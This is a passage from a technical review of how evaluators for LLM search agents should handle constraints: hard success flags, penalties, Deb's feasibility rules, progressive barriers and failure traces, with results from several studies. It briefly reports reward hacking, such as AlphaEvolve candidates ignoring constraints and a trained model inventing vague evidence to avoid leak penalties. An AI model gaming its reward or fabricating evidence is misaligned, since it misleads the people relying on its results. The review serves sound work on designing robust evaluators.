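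The shape of the penalty also matters. If efficiency rises steadily past the 10% limit, no finite weight on the *square* of the violation will keep the optimum within the limit. Close to the limit, the square shrinks much faster than the gain in efficiency, so a slight violation always raises the score. A flat deduction, which is the same for any violation, only needs to exceed the largest possible gain, which is 0.20 for R. A success flag is a flat deduction of infinite size, so the user never has to estimate that gain.

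*Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) describes another variation, in which violations multiply the score by a factor between 0 and 1. If the factor is zero for every violation, this has the same effect as a flag, as long as all working candidates score above zero.

As in Powell and Skolnick's method, a penalty that grows with the violation can also guide a search that has no feasible candidates yet.

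### The case for a hard limit

Ramirez and colleagues argue that constraints should replace fixed weights whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. Their argument is about training neural networks, but most of it also applies to an evaluator that scores an agent's candidates.

The case for a success flag starts from the claim that some requirements should not be traded for a better score. A sorting routine that loses records is useless at any speed. Under a fixed weight, a language model that must never produce unsafe responses might produce a few if that made it slightly more helpful, and the formula would not show whether anyone had agreed to the trade. A limit is also easier to audit than a weight. Raising a limit from 10% to 12% visibly changes the requirement, while lowering a weight has a similar effect but can pass for routine tuning.

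However, people often write preferences as if they were requirements. A mobile network, for example, doesn't stop working when its error rate reaches 10.1%. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a hard constraint can impose a sharper cutoff than the problem justifies, and they recommend penalties for soft preferences and for proxy measurements with no clear threshold.

They also argue that thresholds are easier to state than weights. "At most 10% errors" is in the same units as the measurement, whereas w is in units of efficiency per percentage point of errors, and few users could guess a suitable value for it. In one of their examples, a network had to be trained with at least half its parameters set to zero. Searching for a suitable weight took seven complete training runs, while a method that adjusts the weight during training can do it in one.

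In another of their experiments, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They also tried an adaptive weight, which rises while the constraint is violated and falls when it is satisfied with a margin. Of 20 adjustment-speed settings, 15 landed within a percentage point of the target. Accuracy was 84% at the target, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed weight. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked. An evaluator with a success flag avoids this tuning because it can compare the measurement with the limit.

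But a threshold that is easy to write down can still be wrong. A user who can't say how much an error matters relative to the optimised metric may have no better reason for choosing 10% than 8% or 14%. The choice still sets a trade-off between the two, which the user may never examine, whereas choosing a weight at least forces the user to think about it. A threshold can also be impossible to meet. With a limit of 3%, all three controllers fail and the user gets none of them, while a weighted sum always returns its best compromise.

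Finally, with a success flag, no gain in the primary metric can make up for a violation. This protects the requirement when an agent finds an unexpectedly large gain, but it also means that a tiny violation can rule out such a gain. A controller with 10.1% errors and an efficiency of 4.50 would lose to Q, although it carries about a third more data. The flag also gives no credit for margin below the error limit. A controller with 2% errors and an efficiency of 3.39 loses to Q, which drops more than four times as many blocks for an extra 0.01 in efficiency. A user who values margin has to set a stricter limit or include the error rate in the ranking.

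How much these objections matter depends on whether the limit is a real requirement. If a candidate past the limit is unusable, rejecting it loses nothing, however efficient it is. A practical test is whether the user would accept a candidate slightly past the limit if it were twice as efficient. If so, the limit is a preference, and a flag will sometimes reject the candidate the user would have chosen.

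### Evidence that penalties get traded away

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that if the score is the metric minus a weighted penalty, AlphaEvolve may find solutions that score higher by ignoring the constraint. It recommends raising the weight substantially and, if that fails, adding an instruction that solutions violating the constraint are invalid regardless of score.

An agent that submits R when w is 0.02 has correctly optimised the formula, although the page lists this under reward hacking. Raising the weight changes the formula, and works if the penalty is exact and the weight is high enough. The extra instruction changes only what the LLM reads, so if the LLM still writes a program that violates a constraint, that program can rank first.

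The same page describes a related problem with a weighted sum of sub-scores, where AlphaEvolve may find one that it can raise, concentrate on it and neglect the rest. Google Cloud suggests lowering that sub-score's weight, and expects this to take two or three trial runs. The page gives no figures for how often either problem happens.

Three studies offer measurements or arguments, but all three train a model, so they are only indirect evidence here.

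#### A budget for insulin

*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (Mguni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a controller to give insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The controller had a budget of 40 interventions per simulated day, and in the main version the software blocked any more. A comparison version had no block and instead subtracted a penalty for using insulin, with a weight of 0.1.

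| Version | Interventions per day | Time with glucose in the target range |
|---|---|---|
| Hard budget of 40 | 40.0 | 91.04% |
| Penalty with weight 0.1 | 82.6 | 96.67% |

The controller with the penalty used more than twice the budget of 40 interventions and achieved better glucose control. The penalty made the reward a weighted sum, because it applied to every intervention and not only to those beyond 40. Nothing in the reward marked 40 as a limit, so the controller unsurprisingly exceeded it.

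The comparison is also limited because Mguni and colleagues tried only one weight, trained each version once, and gave the controller with the penalty no information about how much of the budget was left. They conclude that a soft penalty gives no guarantee at any weight they could have tuned fairly, but they can't establish that from a single weight, since a higher one might have kept the controller within the budget of 40.

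The second controller's extra interventions kept the patient's glucose in range for another 5.6% of the day, and neither version let it fall too low. If the budget of 40 interventions is a strict limit, the second controller is unusable, but if 40 was a rough preference, it may be the better of the two.

The block stops the controller when it is about to exceed the budget, whereas a success flag would let it overspend and then mark the whole run as failed.

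#### Predictions without hindsight

*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains LLMs to predict past events, such as court rulings and stock rankings, using only information from before a cutoff date. An answer *leaks* if any of its claims relies on later information. During training, the model writes a group of answers to each question. If any answer leaks, the reward for the whole group depends mainly on avoiding leaks. Only a group with no leaks earns a reward for accurate predictions.

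Zhang and Stadie argue that with any finite weight on leaks, a large enough gain in accuracy can make up for more leaks. Their rule makes that much harder because a model earns the accuracy reward only when every answer in a group is clean. If each answer leaks with probability q, a group of G answers is clean with probability (1 − q)^G. A model that leaks in 10% of its answers therefore produces a clean group of 8 only about 43% of the time.

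The argument against finite weights is overstated, though. Zhang and Stadie score accuracy between 0 and 1 and count leaks in whole claims. If each leaked claim lowered the score by more than 1 point, no answer with a leak could outscore a clean one, which is the exact-penalty condition again. Their other, stronger argument is that the training method rescales rewards according to how much they vary within a group, so if accuracy varies far more than leakage, the penalty has almost no influence on what the model learns. An agent that ranks candidates by their raw scores doesn't have this problem.

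Their first design used a weighted sum, with a weight on leakage that fell from 0.95 to 0.80, and it failed. In the failure they describe, the model learned to invent vague evidence with safe dates rather than to accept leaks in exchange for accuracy. Within 50 training steps, the share of evidence that it cited in its reasoning fell from 88% to 53%, and by step 200, over 90% of its outputs were in the wrong format. The reward didn't measure the use of evidence, and its penalty for bad formatting was too weak.

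In the final version, 0.6% to 3.7% of claims leaked, compared with 2% to 13% when the models had only a prompt instruction. The hard rule in the reward made violations rarer but didn't eliminate them, because the trained model can still break the rule when it answers a new question. A success flag in a search, by contrast, excludes every violation that the evaluator detects.

#### Fixed and adaptive weights for safety

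Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, trained a chat model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness below a threshold. Their method, CS-RLHF, has a fixed penalty that applies only to harmfulness above the threshold. They prove that the excess is at most ε if the weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward for helpfulness. If R_max is 1 and the user tolerates an excess of 0.01, a weight of 100 is enough. (The proof assumes that the best permitted model has a reward of at least zero. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the weight has to be twice as high.)

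This bound is weaker than exactness, because halving the tolerated excess requires doubling the weight. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate weight in practice and also tested other settings. When the weight varied between 3 and 10 during training, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, remained unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, all the responses they plotted were on the safe side of the threshold, but many were much less helpful. Because the fixed weight was also at least three times as large, the comparison doesn't show whether fixing the weight or raising it made the difference.

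A second experiment separated the effect of the penalty from that of the model that measures harmfulness. Pandit and colleagues combined two penalties with two such models, and people judged the responses. One penalty came from Safe-RLHF, an earlier method with an adaptive weight.

| Model that measures harmfulness | Safe responses, adaptive weight | Safe responses, fixed penalty on the excess |
|---|---|---|
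| From Safe-RLHF | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| From CS-RLHF | 75.3% | 93.6% |

The fixed penalty added 6.3 percentage points with the older measurement and 18.3 with the new one. The share of responses that were both safe and helpful also rose, from 59.2% to 63.0% with the older measurement and from 65.6% to 90.3% with the new one. Enforcing a constraint more firmly helped in both cases, but how much it helped depended on how well the system could detect violations.

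### When a weighted sum or a Pareto search is better

A weighted sum is the right choice when the user knows how much one metric is worth in terms of the other. Suppose an agent is writing a delivery schedule, and the company refunds €50 for each late parcel. The company's actual objective is revenue minus €50 per late parcel, and a rule that at most 5% of parcels may be late could reject the most profitable schedule. A weighted sum can't select some Pareto-optimal schedules, but that doesn't matter here because the company prefers the ones it does select.

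Weighted sums are also convenient for exploring trade-offs. *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization to Improve Reliability and Cost* (2019) notes that solving a problem repeatedly with different weights is usually an efficient way to get at least a rough picture of the Pareto frontier, though it may miss compromises in the nonconvex parts. Google Cloud recommends a weighted sum as the simplest way to start when a user has several goals. It advises rescaling the measurements to similar ranges before adding them, and avoiding ratios such as accuracy divided by delay times memory, which are numerically unstable.

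But Google Cloud keeps correctness and feasibility out of the sum. A wrong or infeasible candidate gets a failure score however fast or cheap it is, and Google Cloud calls this the primary defence against an agent that games its metric. The flag therefore enforces the requirements, while the weighted sum balances preferences among the candidates that pass.

A Pareto search suits a user who can't choose a weight or a limit before seeing what is possible. The search would keep P, Q and R, and the user could then decide whether going from Q to R is worthwhile, since it raises efficiency by 0.20 and errors by five percentage points. But much of the search may go to candidates the user would never accept, such as a very efficient controller that loses 40% of its blocks. A loose limit can rule those out. For example, the evaluator could fail any controller with more than 20% errors, and the search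 could map the frontier among the rest.

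## Near misses and the information a pass/fail signal discards

If a success flag allows a controller to lose at most 10% of its blocks, a controller that loses 10.1% and one that loses 60% both fail. The first is a *near miss* that a small edit might make feasible, while the second probably needs a new design. A ranking based only on the flag leaves out this difference, along with the failed candidates' primary metrics and the number of constraints each one broke.

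This does little harm while some candidates pass, because the feasible ones can still be ranked. But if every candidate fails, they all tie, and an agent that chooses parents by rank chooses at random. Such a flat stretch of scores is called a *plateau*. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* warns AlphaEvolve users about the same effect with any binary score. The system can't distinguish a near miss from a poor solution, so parent selection stalls.

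### How the plateau depends on the feasible share

Suppose that a share p of the candidates an agent submits is feasible, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of finding at least one feasible candidate is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Feasible share p | 20 attempts | 200 attempts | 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
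| 10% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 86% |

If 30% of candidate solutions are feasible, a plain pass/fail flag is unlikely to slow the search much. If only 1% are, 20 attempts usually produce no feasible solution, and even 200 produce none about 13% of the time. At ten minutes per evaluation, the longest Google Cloud recommends, running 200 attempts one after another takes about 33 hours.

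Each extra constraint tends to reduce the share of candidates that are feasible. If a candidate has an even chance of meeting each of seven independent constraints, it has a 1 in 128 chance (about 0.8%) of meeting them all.

A search can fail many times early on without being stuck. If 14% of candidate solutions were feasible, 20 attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time, so 20 failures rule out only feasible shares well above 14%.

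LLM attempts are rarely independent, though. A model tends to repeat its mistakes when it gets the same prompt again, so all its attempts at a hard task may fail. The feasible share also changes during a run. Once the agent has one feasible program, small edits to it are usually more likely to pass than programs written from scratch. The plateau is therefore mainly a danger at the start, or when an agent abandons a working design for a new one.

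*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) describes a task in which an LLM had to write a program that places 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest of the 165 triangles they form is as large as possible. The starting program returned 11 zeros and scored 0.0. The score could not guide the search until the LLM wrote a program that put all 11 points inside the triangle, so every run began with a long stretch of invalid output.

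In one run, the LLM's program created a second plateau. The program ran a numerical search for good positions over a square larger than the triangle, and added a penalty of 1,000 for each point outside the triangle. Moving an outside point closer to the triangle didn't change the penalty, so the penalty couldn't guide the search back towards the triangle. The LLM kept editing this design, and most of its edits broke the constraint and scored 0.0.

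A program that avoided this problem gave the triangle's edges to a standard solver as inequality constraints. These were also hard limits, but the solver could calculate how far each point was from each edge, which shows that a search can enforce a hard limit and still measure the size of a violation.

### Google Cloud's conflicting advice

Google Cloud advises keeping correctness and feasibility out of the score, but its *Evaluator implementation patterns* page recommends soft penalties even for hard constraints. It recommends basing these penalties on how close a candidate is to being feasible, because they give the search more information than pass or fail.

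In its example, a program that passes four of five tests should score 0.8. If the evaluator returned `None`, AlphaEvolve would ignore this nearly correct program. The same page suggests penalising reward hacking with a flat score of −10,000 or −100,000. If an evaluator gave that score to every program with a failed test, a program that passed four tests would score the same as one that passed none.

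Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* suggests combining a flat penalty with a graded one. The evaluator first checks whether the code is valid and safe to run, and gives a flat penalty such as −10¹² if it isn't. It then runs the functional tests and uses the share passed to help calculate a penalty. Only a program that is both safe and correct goes on to the performance tests.

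The two approaches are compatible as long as partial credit never ranks a failed program above a working one. This condition can easily be violated when working programs have negative scores, as they do when the metric is a delay, because a broken program that gets 0.8 for its tests then ranks above every correct one.

Subtracting 10,000 from every partial score would fix this. The program that passed four tests then scores −9,999.2 and one that passed none scores −10,000, so they keep their order but both rank below any program with a delay of less than about ten seconds. This works only if the agent chooses parents by rank, because such large numbers distort random selection weighted by score.

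*Scoring approaches* has a similar rule for breaking ties in a tournament game. The score is the number of matches won plus w times the share of points scored, with w below 1. With w = 0.5, a program that wins two matches and scores every possible point gets 2.5, while any program with three wins gets at least 3.

Google Cloud gives no measurements to support its recommendations. Three groups have run experiments comparing similar choices, but all three trained a model, so their evidence is also indirect.

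### Replacing a gate with a penalty

*Beyond Inference-Time Search* (Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison. It trains a 14-billion-parameter coding model to write programs that choose the set of items with the highest total value, where some pairs are worth more or less together than apart. A feasible set must stay within size limits, include any prerequisites, avoid forbidden pairs and take at most one item from each group.

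For each problem, the model wrote 64 programs, and the training method compared their rewards. The largest part of the reward, weighted 0.7, depended on the value of the selection, scaled to between 0 and 1. In the main version, called Hero, this part was zero if the selection broke any constraint. In the comparison version, each violation subtracted 0.15 from the scaled value, to a minimum of zero. Massoudi and colleagues trained each version three times and tested each trained model on 1,000 new problems.

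| Reward for the value of a selection | Feasible selections | Average gap to the best known value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero after any violation | 97.8% | 4.1% |
| 0.15 off for each violation | 57.4% | 43.5% |

The gap counts every infeasible selection as 100%, so the 42.6% of selections that failed account for nearly all of the penalty version's 43.5% gap. The penalty version's feasible selections must have been very close to the best known values, so the penalty seems to have harmed feasibility but not the quality of the solutions that passed.

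But a penalty of 0.15 per violation is too small to enforce the constraints. A selection with a scaled value of 0.9 and two violations gets 0.60, while a feasible one with a value of 0.5 gets 0.50. Both versions also gave a small separate bonus for feasibility, which roughly cancels that lead in the total reward. With only one violation, though, the infeasible selection's total is clearly higher, at about 0.52 to 0.41. The experiment is good evidence against this weight, but not against graded penalties in general. A deduction of 1 per violation would have left no infeasible selection with a positive score, just as the gate does.

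Hero's reward wasn't purely pass/fail either. In both versions, a minor part of the reward fell by 0.03 for each violation, up to 0.2. Two infeasible programs with different numbers of violations could therefore earn different rewards even when the main part was zero for both. The training method rescales rewards within each group of 64, so this small difference could have some influence when a whole group failed.

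Groups with no feasible program were uncommon. Massoudi and colleagues repeated the training with extra logging and found at least one feasible program in 86% of 1,284 groups. The average number of feasible programs per group rose from 23 early on to 51 late in training. The gate therefore had little chance to cause a plateau, and the result doesn't show how the gate would perform on a task where nearly everything fails.

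In the same logs, about 59% of all the programs were feasible, yet 14% of the groups of 64 had no feasible program. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 59% chance of success, such a group would almost never have occurred. Failures were concentrated in certain groups, so a high average feasible share can hide individual problems on which every attempt fails.

Another of their experiments is a reason for caution about the 40-point difference between the gate and the penalty. When they kept the hard gate and changed only the formula for scaling the values, the share of feasible selections fell to 57.5% and 55.2% in two training runs and was 98.5% in the third. Changing a detail unrelated to the gate could therefore lower that share as much as removing the gate.

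Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, tested a gate on mathematical proofs, with a correct answer as the requirement. A language model judges correctness and rates the reasoning from 1 to 5. A correct answer earns a reward of 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its reasoning, and a wrong answer earns nothing. They compared this with a soft gate, which lets wrong answers earn something, and with no gate, where the reward is a weighted sum of correctness and reasoning.

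The trained models solved 45.65% of the test problems with the hard gate, 41.30% with the soft gate and 39.13% with none. The gated models did better, but only 46 of the dataset's 151 problems were left for testing after 105 went into training. The percentages match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers, and a difference of two or three problems could easily be chance.

Without a gate, 34.2% of the wrong answers got at least 3 out of 5 for their reasoning. According to Tu and colleagues, the rating reflects how fluent and well structured an argument is, and a model can earn this partial credit by copying the claim it has to prove and adding invalid steps. Partial credit can guide a search towards feasibility only if it rises as candidates get closer to being feasible. The number of failed tests or how far an error exceeds its limit measures this much better than a general rating of quality.

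### Graded measurements behind a gate

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, compared a gate with a penalty, and also compared a binary safety signal with a graded one. They trained models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. During training, a separate network called a safety critic estimates whether the robot can still avoid a violation. If it can, the model is trained only on the task reward, and if not, it is trained only to move the robot back towards safety.

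The alternative subtracted a penalty from the task reward, using the same critic and a weight that adapted during training. On a navigation task, the robot reached the goal without any violation in 54% of trials with the gate and 33% with the penalty. The average safety cost per trial was also lower with the gate, at 6.9 compared with 7.8. Tayal and Nambi report this comparison for one task only.

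In another experiment, they kept the gate and changed what the critic learned from. The graded version used ratings from a vision-language model, based on factors such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the room left to manoeuvre. The binary version recorded only whether a collision occurred.

| Task | Success, binary | Success, graded | Safety cost, binary | Safety cost, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
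| TurtleBot, navigation | 31% | 54% | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES, navigation | 65% | 68% | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 60% | 49% | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Franka arm, reaching | 25% | 45% | 1.20 | 3.50 |

The binary signal led to much lower success on two tasks. Tayal and Nambi attribute this to the signal carrying no information except at the point of collision, which makes the gate treat too many situations as unsafe, so the robot avoids places it needs to go. That would also explain the lower safety cost on both tasks. On Safety-CHORES navigation, success differed by only 3 percentage points, about the typical variation between training runs. On the fetching task, the binary version succeeded more often but had a higher safety cost.

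A graded signal helped here and hurt in the Hero comparison, but the two experiments used it for different purposes. Hero's graded penalty let a high metric value make up for a violation. In ShieldVLA, the graded signal helped the critic locate the unsafe region, and the gate still prevented the task reward from offsetting the danger. A system can therefore measure how bad a violation is without letting a high metric value offset it.

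In the practitioner's guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) advises adding partial credit when a model's reward is stuck at zero, then making the reward depend on correctness if the model starts to exploit a reward with several parts.

For an agent that searches with fixed weights, a poorly chosen penalty is easier to undo because the user can re-rank the stored candidates with a different rule. The agent may also receive the size of each violation as text, even if that size doesn't affect the ranking.

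### A limit that rejects the whole starting population

In *Agentic Optimization* (Mashak and Schrum, 2026), an LLM agent doesn't write solutions itself. It chooses an evolutionary algorithm for an engineering problem, configures it, and reads the results before it decides what to run next. Its options include three ways of handling each constraint:

- *Penalty* mode subtracts 0.25r from a candidate's fitness, or score, where r is the size of the violation as a fraction of the threshold. The candidate can still become a parent.
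- *Death* mode gives the candidate the worst possible fitness. It uses up an evaluation but can't become a parent, as with a success flag.
- *Hard* mode enforces the constraint while the algorithm is creating candidates, so it never produces one that breaks the constraint.

One task was to design a molecule that blocks an enzyme of the virus that causes COVID-19. The molecule had to weigh between 300 and 550 daltons, a range typical of drugs, but random molecules in the algorithms' format averaged about 90. With the lower limit in death mode, the entire starting population would have failed. For the runs without an agent, Mashak and Schrum therefore put this limit in hard mode and built the starting population from modified pieces of drug-like molecules.

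Hard mode works here because software can calculate a molecule's weight before running the slow simulation of how well the molecule binds. In link adaptation, software can't calculate the error rate in advance.

Penalty mode would have guided the algorithm toward the 300-dalton limit. A molecule of 90 daltons falls 70% short and loses 0.175, while one of 270 daltons falls 10% short and loses 0.025. Among molecules below the limit, heavier ones would therefore rank higher, other things being equal. But a deduction of 0.025 is small enough that a molecule slightly under the limit could win if it did better on the other measurements.

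In Mashak and Schrum's experiments, the agents chose one of the three modes together with an algorithm, a population size and a budget, so the results don't isolate the effect of the mode. The researchers think population size is the most likely reason some agents beat the standard configurations. The starting population had the largest effect on the molecule task. Every run that started with molecules already known to act on the enzyme did better than every run that started without them. A user who has a working design should probably give it to the agent before experimenting with penalties.

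### Ranking failures below every success

Kalyanmoy Deb's *feasibility rules*, from 2000, keep the guarantee of a success flag and still give failed candidates an order. *Variable Functioning and Its Application to Large Scale Steel Frame Design Optimization* (2022) states them as three rules for comparing two candidates:

1. If both are feasible, the one with the better primary metric wins.
2. If only one is feasible, it wins.
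3. If neither is feasible, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

The first two of Deb's rules match a success flag, and the third ranks the failures that a flag leaves tied. It compares infeasible solutions only by their violations, whereas Powell and Skolnick's older method also uses their objective values. While every candidate fails, the search minimises only the violation.

Violations of different constraints need a common scale before they are added together. Suppose a controller is 4 percentage points over its error limit and 200 megabytes over its memory limit. Adding 4 and 200 would make the error violation almost irrelevant. The steel-frame study divides each violation by the largest one so far for that constraint. If those were 10 points and 1,000 megabytes, the total is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. One extreme failure can distort this scale. If a later program exceeded the memory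 limit by 100,000 megabytes, the same 200-megabyte violation would then count for only 0.002.

Deb also turned the rules into a single score. A feasible candidate keeps its primary metric, and an infeasible one gets the metric of the worst feasible candidate, made worse by its own total violation. Suppose controllers P and Q, with efficiencies of 3.30 and 3.40, are compared with R, which has 14% errors, and S, which has 20%. If the largest violation so far is 10 points, the scaled violations of R and S are 0.4 and 1.0, and their scores are 3.30 − 0.4 = 2.90 and 3.30 − 1.0 = 2.30. R's own efficiency of 3.60 does not affect its score. The order is therefore Q, P, R, S.

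LLM searches with fixed weights can use the same order. *PharmAgent* (2026) adapts three existing LLM systems to design molecules under seven constraints. Two of them, MOLLEO and ExLLM, rank feasible molecules first, by target score, and then infeasible ones by total violation. The prompts also list the thresholds and the measured properties and violations of earlier molecules. The third, SEISMO, gets the same priority only through an instruction and feedback in its conversation, and still chooses what to try.

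*Preference-Based Constraint Handling for Multi-Objective Design-Decision Optimisation* (2026) applies Deb's rules to engineering design and requires the recommended design to be feasible. If the search hasn't found a feasible design, the method makes no recommendation rather than relaxing a hard constraint. An agent needs a similar check, because Deb's rules can rank an infeasible candidate first when nothing has passed.

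A formula that rewards the objective only after the constraints hold can have a similar effect. Wei, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *TopoSizing*, use one to choose component sizes for analogue circuits, with an LLM guiding a conventional optimiser. They convert every measurement F into a score r by comparing it with its specification C:

r = ±(F − C) / max(|F|, |C|),

with a plus sign for measurements that should be high and a minus sign for those that should be low. A positive r means that the circuit exceeds the specification. The total score adds up the negative values of r for all measurements except the target, the one that the search has to improve. The target can add a positive amount only if the circuit meets all the other specifications. Otherwise, it adds either zero or its own negative value.

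One of their amplifiers must have a gain of at least 40 decibels and use at most 0.5 milliwatts. Suppose power is the target, and the circuit meets its other specifications. A circuit with a gain of 42 decibels that uses 0.4 milliwatts scores 0.2. If the gain is 36 decibels, the score is −0.1 and the saving in power adds nothing to it.

But the formula doesn't always rank feasible circuits first. A circuit that meets the gain requirement but uses 1 milliwatt scores −0.5, because it misses the specification for power, the target metric. It ranks below the circuit with too little gain, which scores −0.1. That order is reasonable if 0.5 milliwatts is a strict limit, because both circuits are then infeasible. But if power is only something to reduce, only the circuit using 1 milliwatt is feasible, and it should rank higher. Wei and colleagues compare their optimiser with others but don't test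 this scoring rule against a flag or a weighted sum.

### Loosening the limit and tightening it again

*A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization* (2023) criticises Deb's second rule because it ranks a slightly infeasible solution with a better objective below any feasible one. That ranking is correct for choosing a winner if the limit is a real requirement, but it may be a mistake for choosing a parent, because a small edit might make the infeasible solution feasible.

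The *ε-constrained method* temporarily lets near misses compete on the objective. (It differs from the epsilon-constraint method, which solves a problem repeatedly with different limits.) The method, as described in *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (2018), treats candidates as feasible if their total violation is at most ε and compares them on the objective. Candidates beyond ε are ranked by violation first. When ε is zero, only candidates with no violation compete on the objective.

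A search can start with a large ε and reduce it in stages. For the link-adaptation task, an agent might begin with a limit of 15% errors, move to 12% and finish at 10%. In the first stage, R would pass and rank above Q because R is more efficient. In the second, R would fail, but by then the agent might have found a version of it with fewer errors. *Decomposition Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) describes a method that adjusts ε automatically according to the share of feasible solutions in the population.

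A loose limit can also waste much of the budget. If R's efficiency depends on sending too much data in poor conditions, no small edit will bring its errors below 10%, and no candidate derived from it will lead to a feasible solution. The agent might also drop Q while the limit is loose. *The MOEADr Package* (2018) points out that such rankings don't guarantee that feasible solutions stay in the population, and recommends keeping the best feasible ones in a separate archive. An LLM agent can likewise keep a separate file containing its best program that passes the final limit.

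The *progressive barrier* builds this protection into the search. Its predecessor, the extreme barrier, works like a success flag. If a search with the extreme barrier has no feasible starting point, it can first minimise the total violation and then improve the objective among feasible points. According to *Adaptive direct search algorithms with relaxable and quantifiable constraints* (2026), this two-phase approach may discard useful information about the objective at infeasible points.

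The progressive barrier works on feasibility and the objective at the same time. It accepts infeasible points up to a maximum violation, which it lowers as the search proceeds. It also keeps the best feasible and best infeasible solutions so far, and can search for improvements around each. Searching around the infeasible one can approach the limit from the other side, perhaps from a region that is hard to reach from the feasible one, while the feasible one remains available as the answer.

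*Parallel versions of the mesh adaptive direct search algorithm* (2026) reports that the progressive barrier is more complicated than the extreme barrier but more effective, and that it is the default in NOMAD, a software package for this type of optimisation. NOMAD adjusts numerical settings, so this result may not carry over to an LLM that rewrites whole programs. But an agent could easily copy the idea by taking some parents from the best feasible programs and others from the most promising near misses.

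All these methods need a measurement of the violation. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) notes that the extreme barrier ignores how far a point is from meeting a constraint, so it also works when that distance can't be measured. It therefore suits crashes, and the same evaluator could exclude crashed programs from the ranking while using the size of the violation to order those that run but exceed the limit.

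## What agents do with failure traces

An optimiser that receives only a success flag gets the same signal from every failed candidate. An LLM can also read the failure trace, which might show that a controller lost 12% of its blocks on three trajectories when the limit was 10%. Failed candidates still rank equally, but the LLM has a specific fault to correct when it edits one, so the search has some direction.

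A failure trace helps only if it reaches the LLM and contains something the LLM couldn't have worked out from the code. A controller that keeps only correct programs loses the traces of incorrect ones unless it passes them on separately.

### What a trace can contain

Suppose the failed candidate is a link-adaptation controller. Its evaluator could return traces with very different amounts of detail:

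| Kind of trace | Example | What it lets the agent do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare failure | "Failed" | Try something else |
| Stack trace | "Index out of range, line 41" | Go to the line that crashed |
| Name of the constraint | "Block error rate over the limit" | Work on errors and leave memory use alone |
| Size of the violation | "Error rate 12%, limit 10%" | Judge how large a change it needs |
| Suggested repair | "Lower the signal estimate by 0.5 decibels" | Apply the change and test it |

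A stack trace lists the function calls that led to a crash, so a program that breaks a limit without crashing doesn't produce one. The size of a violation can be measured, but a suggested repair is only a guess.

Knowing the size of a violation can reduce the number of evaluations an agent needs. Suppose a controller subtracts a safety offset from its signal estimate and must lose no more than 10% of blocks. A larger offset loses fewer blocks but also delivers less data, so the agent wants the smallest offset that passes. An offset of 0 decibels fails and an offset of 4 passes. If the agent sees only pass or fail, it can halve the range with each evaluation, and needs five more to narrow it to 0.125 decibels. If it also sees that the controller lost 14% of blocks at 0 decibels and 6% at 4, a straight line between those points reaches the 10% limit at 2 decibels. The agent can start there,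 and if the true curve is fairly smooth, one or two corrections should be enough.

A conventional optimiser could do the same calculation, and methods such as the progressive barrier already use the size of a violation. An LLM has an advantage with other kinds of trace because it can connect an error message to a line of code, or a constraint's name to the part of the program that affects it.

### CHECKMATE's verifier and its five types of failure

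In *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code*, Semmelrock, Strizzolo and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator that can identify which constraint a candidate broke. Their tool, CHECKMATE, plugs into OpenEvolve, and its candidates are Python programs that solve industrial planning problems. The user describes the problem in ordinary language for the LLM and writes a formal specification of a valid solution for the verifier. The verifier is an existing constraint solver, such as clingo, used here only to check the candidates' solutions.

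CHECKMATE evaluates a program on one training problem at a time:

1. It runs the program. If the program crashes or exceeds its time or memory limit, CHECKMATE records a failure and the reason.
2. It checks that the output is complete and in the right form.
3. The verifier compares the output with the specification and returns "correct" or "incorrect". It can also list the constraints that the output violates.
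4. CHECKMATE scores the result, using the verdict, the running time, the memory use and the quality of the solution.

Evaluation stops after three failures in a row, and the remaining problems count as failed. Each problem has a ten-minute limit, so a program that never works takes at most about half an hour to evaluate. But a program that fails the first three problems gets no credit for later ones it could have solved.

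The score rises with the number of training problems solved, so CHECKMATE doesn't apply a strict success flag to the whole program. Semmelrock and colleagues also recommend including some very easy problems, because the score isn't useful until a program solves at least one.

CHECKMATE distinguishes five types of failure:

- *Execution exceptions*: the code doesn't compile, or it crashes.
- *Intentional exceptions*: the program stops itself and reports what went wrong.
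- *Exceeded resources*: the program runs out of time or memory.
- *Syntactic errors*: the output is incomplete or in the wrong form.
- *Semantic errors*: the output has the right form but isn't a valid solution.

For each failure, the trace lists the training problem, the type of failure and a suggested repair, which may include the stack trace or the violated constraints. CHECKMATE stores the trace with the program, and the LLM receives it whenever that program becomes a parent.

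A verifier can name a broken constraint only if it has a solution to check, but a program that gets stuck halfway through its search may return nothing. The intentional exceptions cover this case. The *Failure Protocol*, an instruction in the prompt, tells the LLM to write programs that explain such failures. When failure looks likely, the program should report that the problem has no solution, that a solution exists but its own method won't find it, or that it can't undo an earlier wrong decision. It can add other useful details, such as which parts were left over when packing parts into bins.

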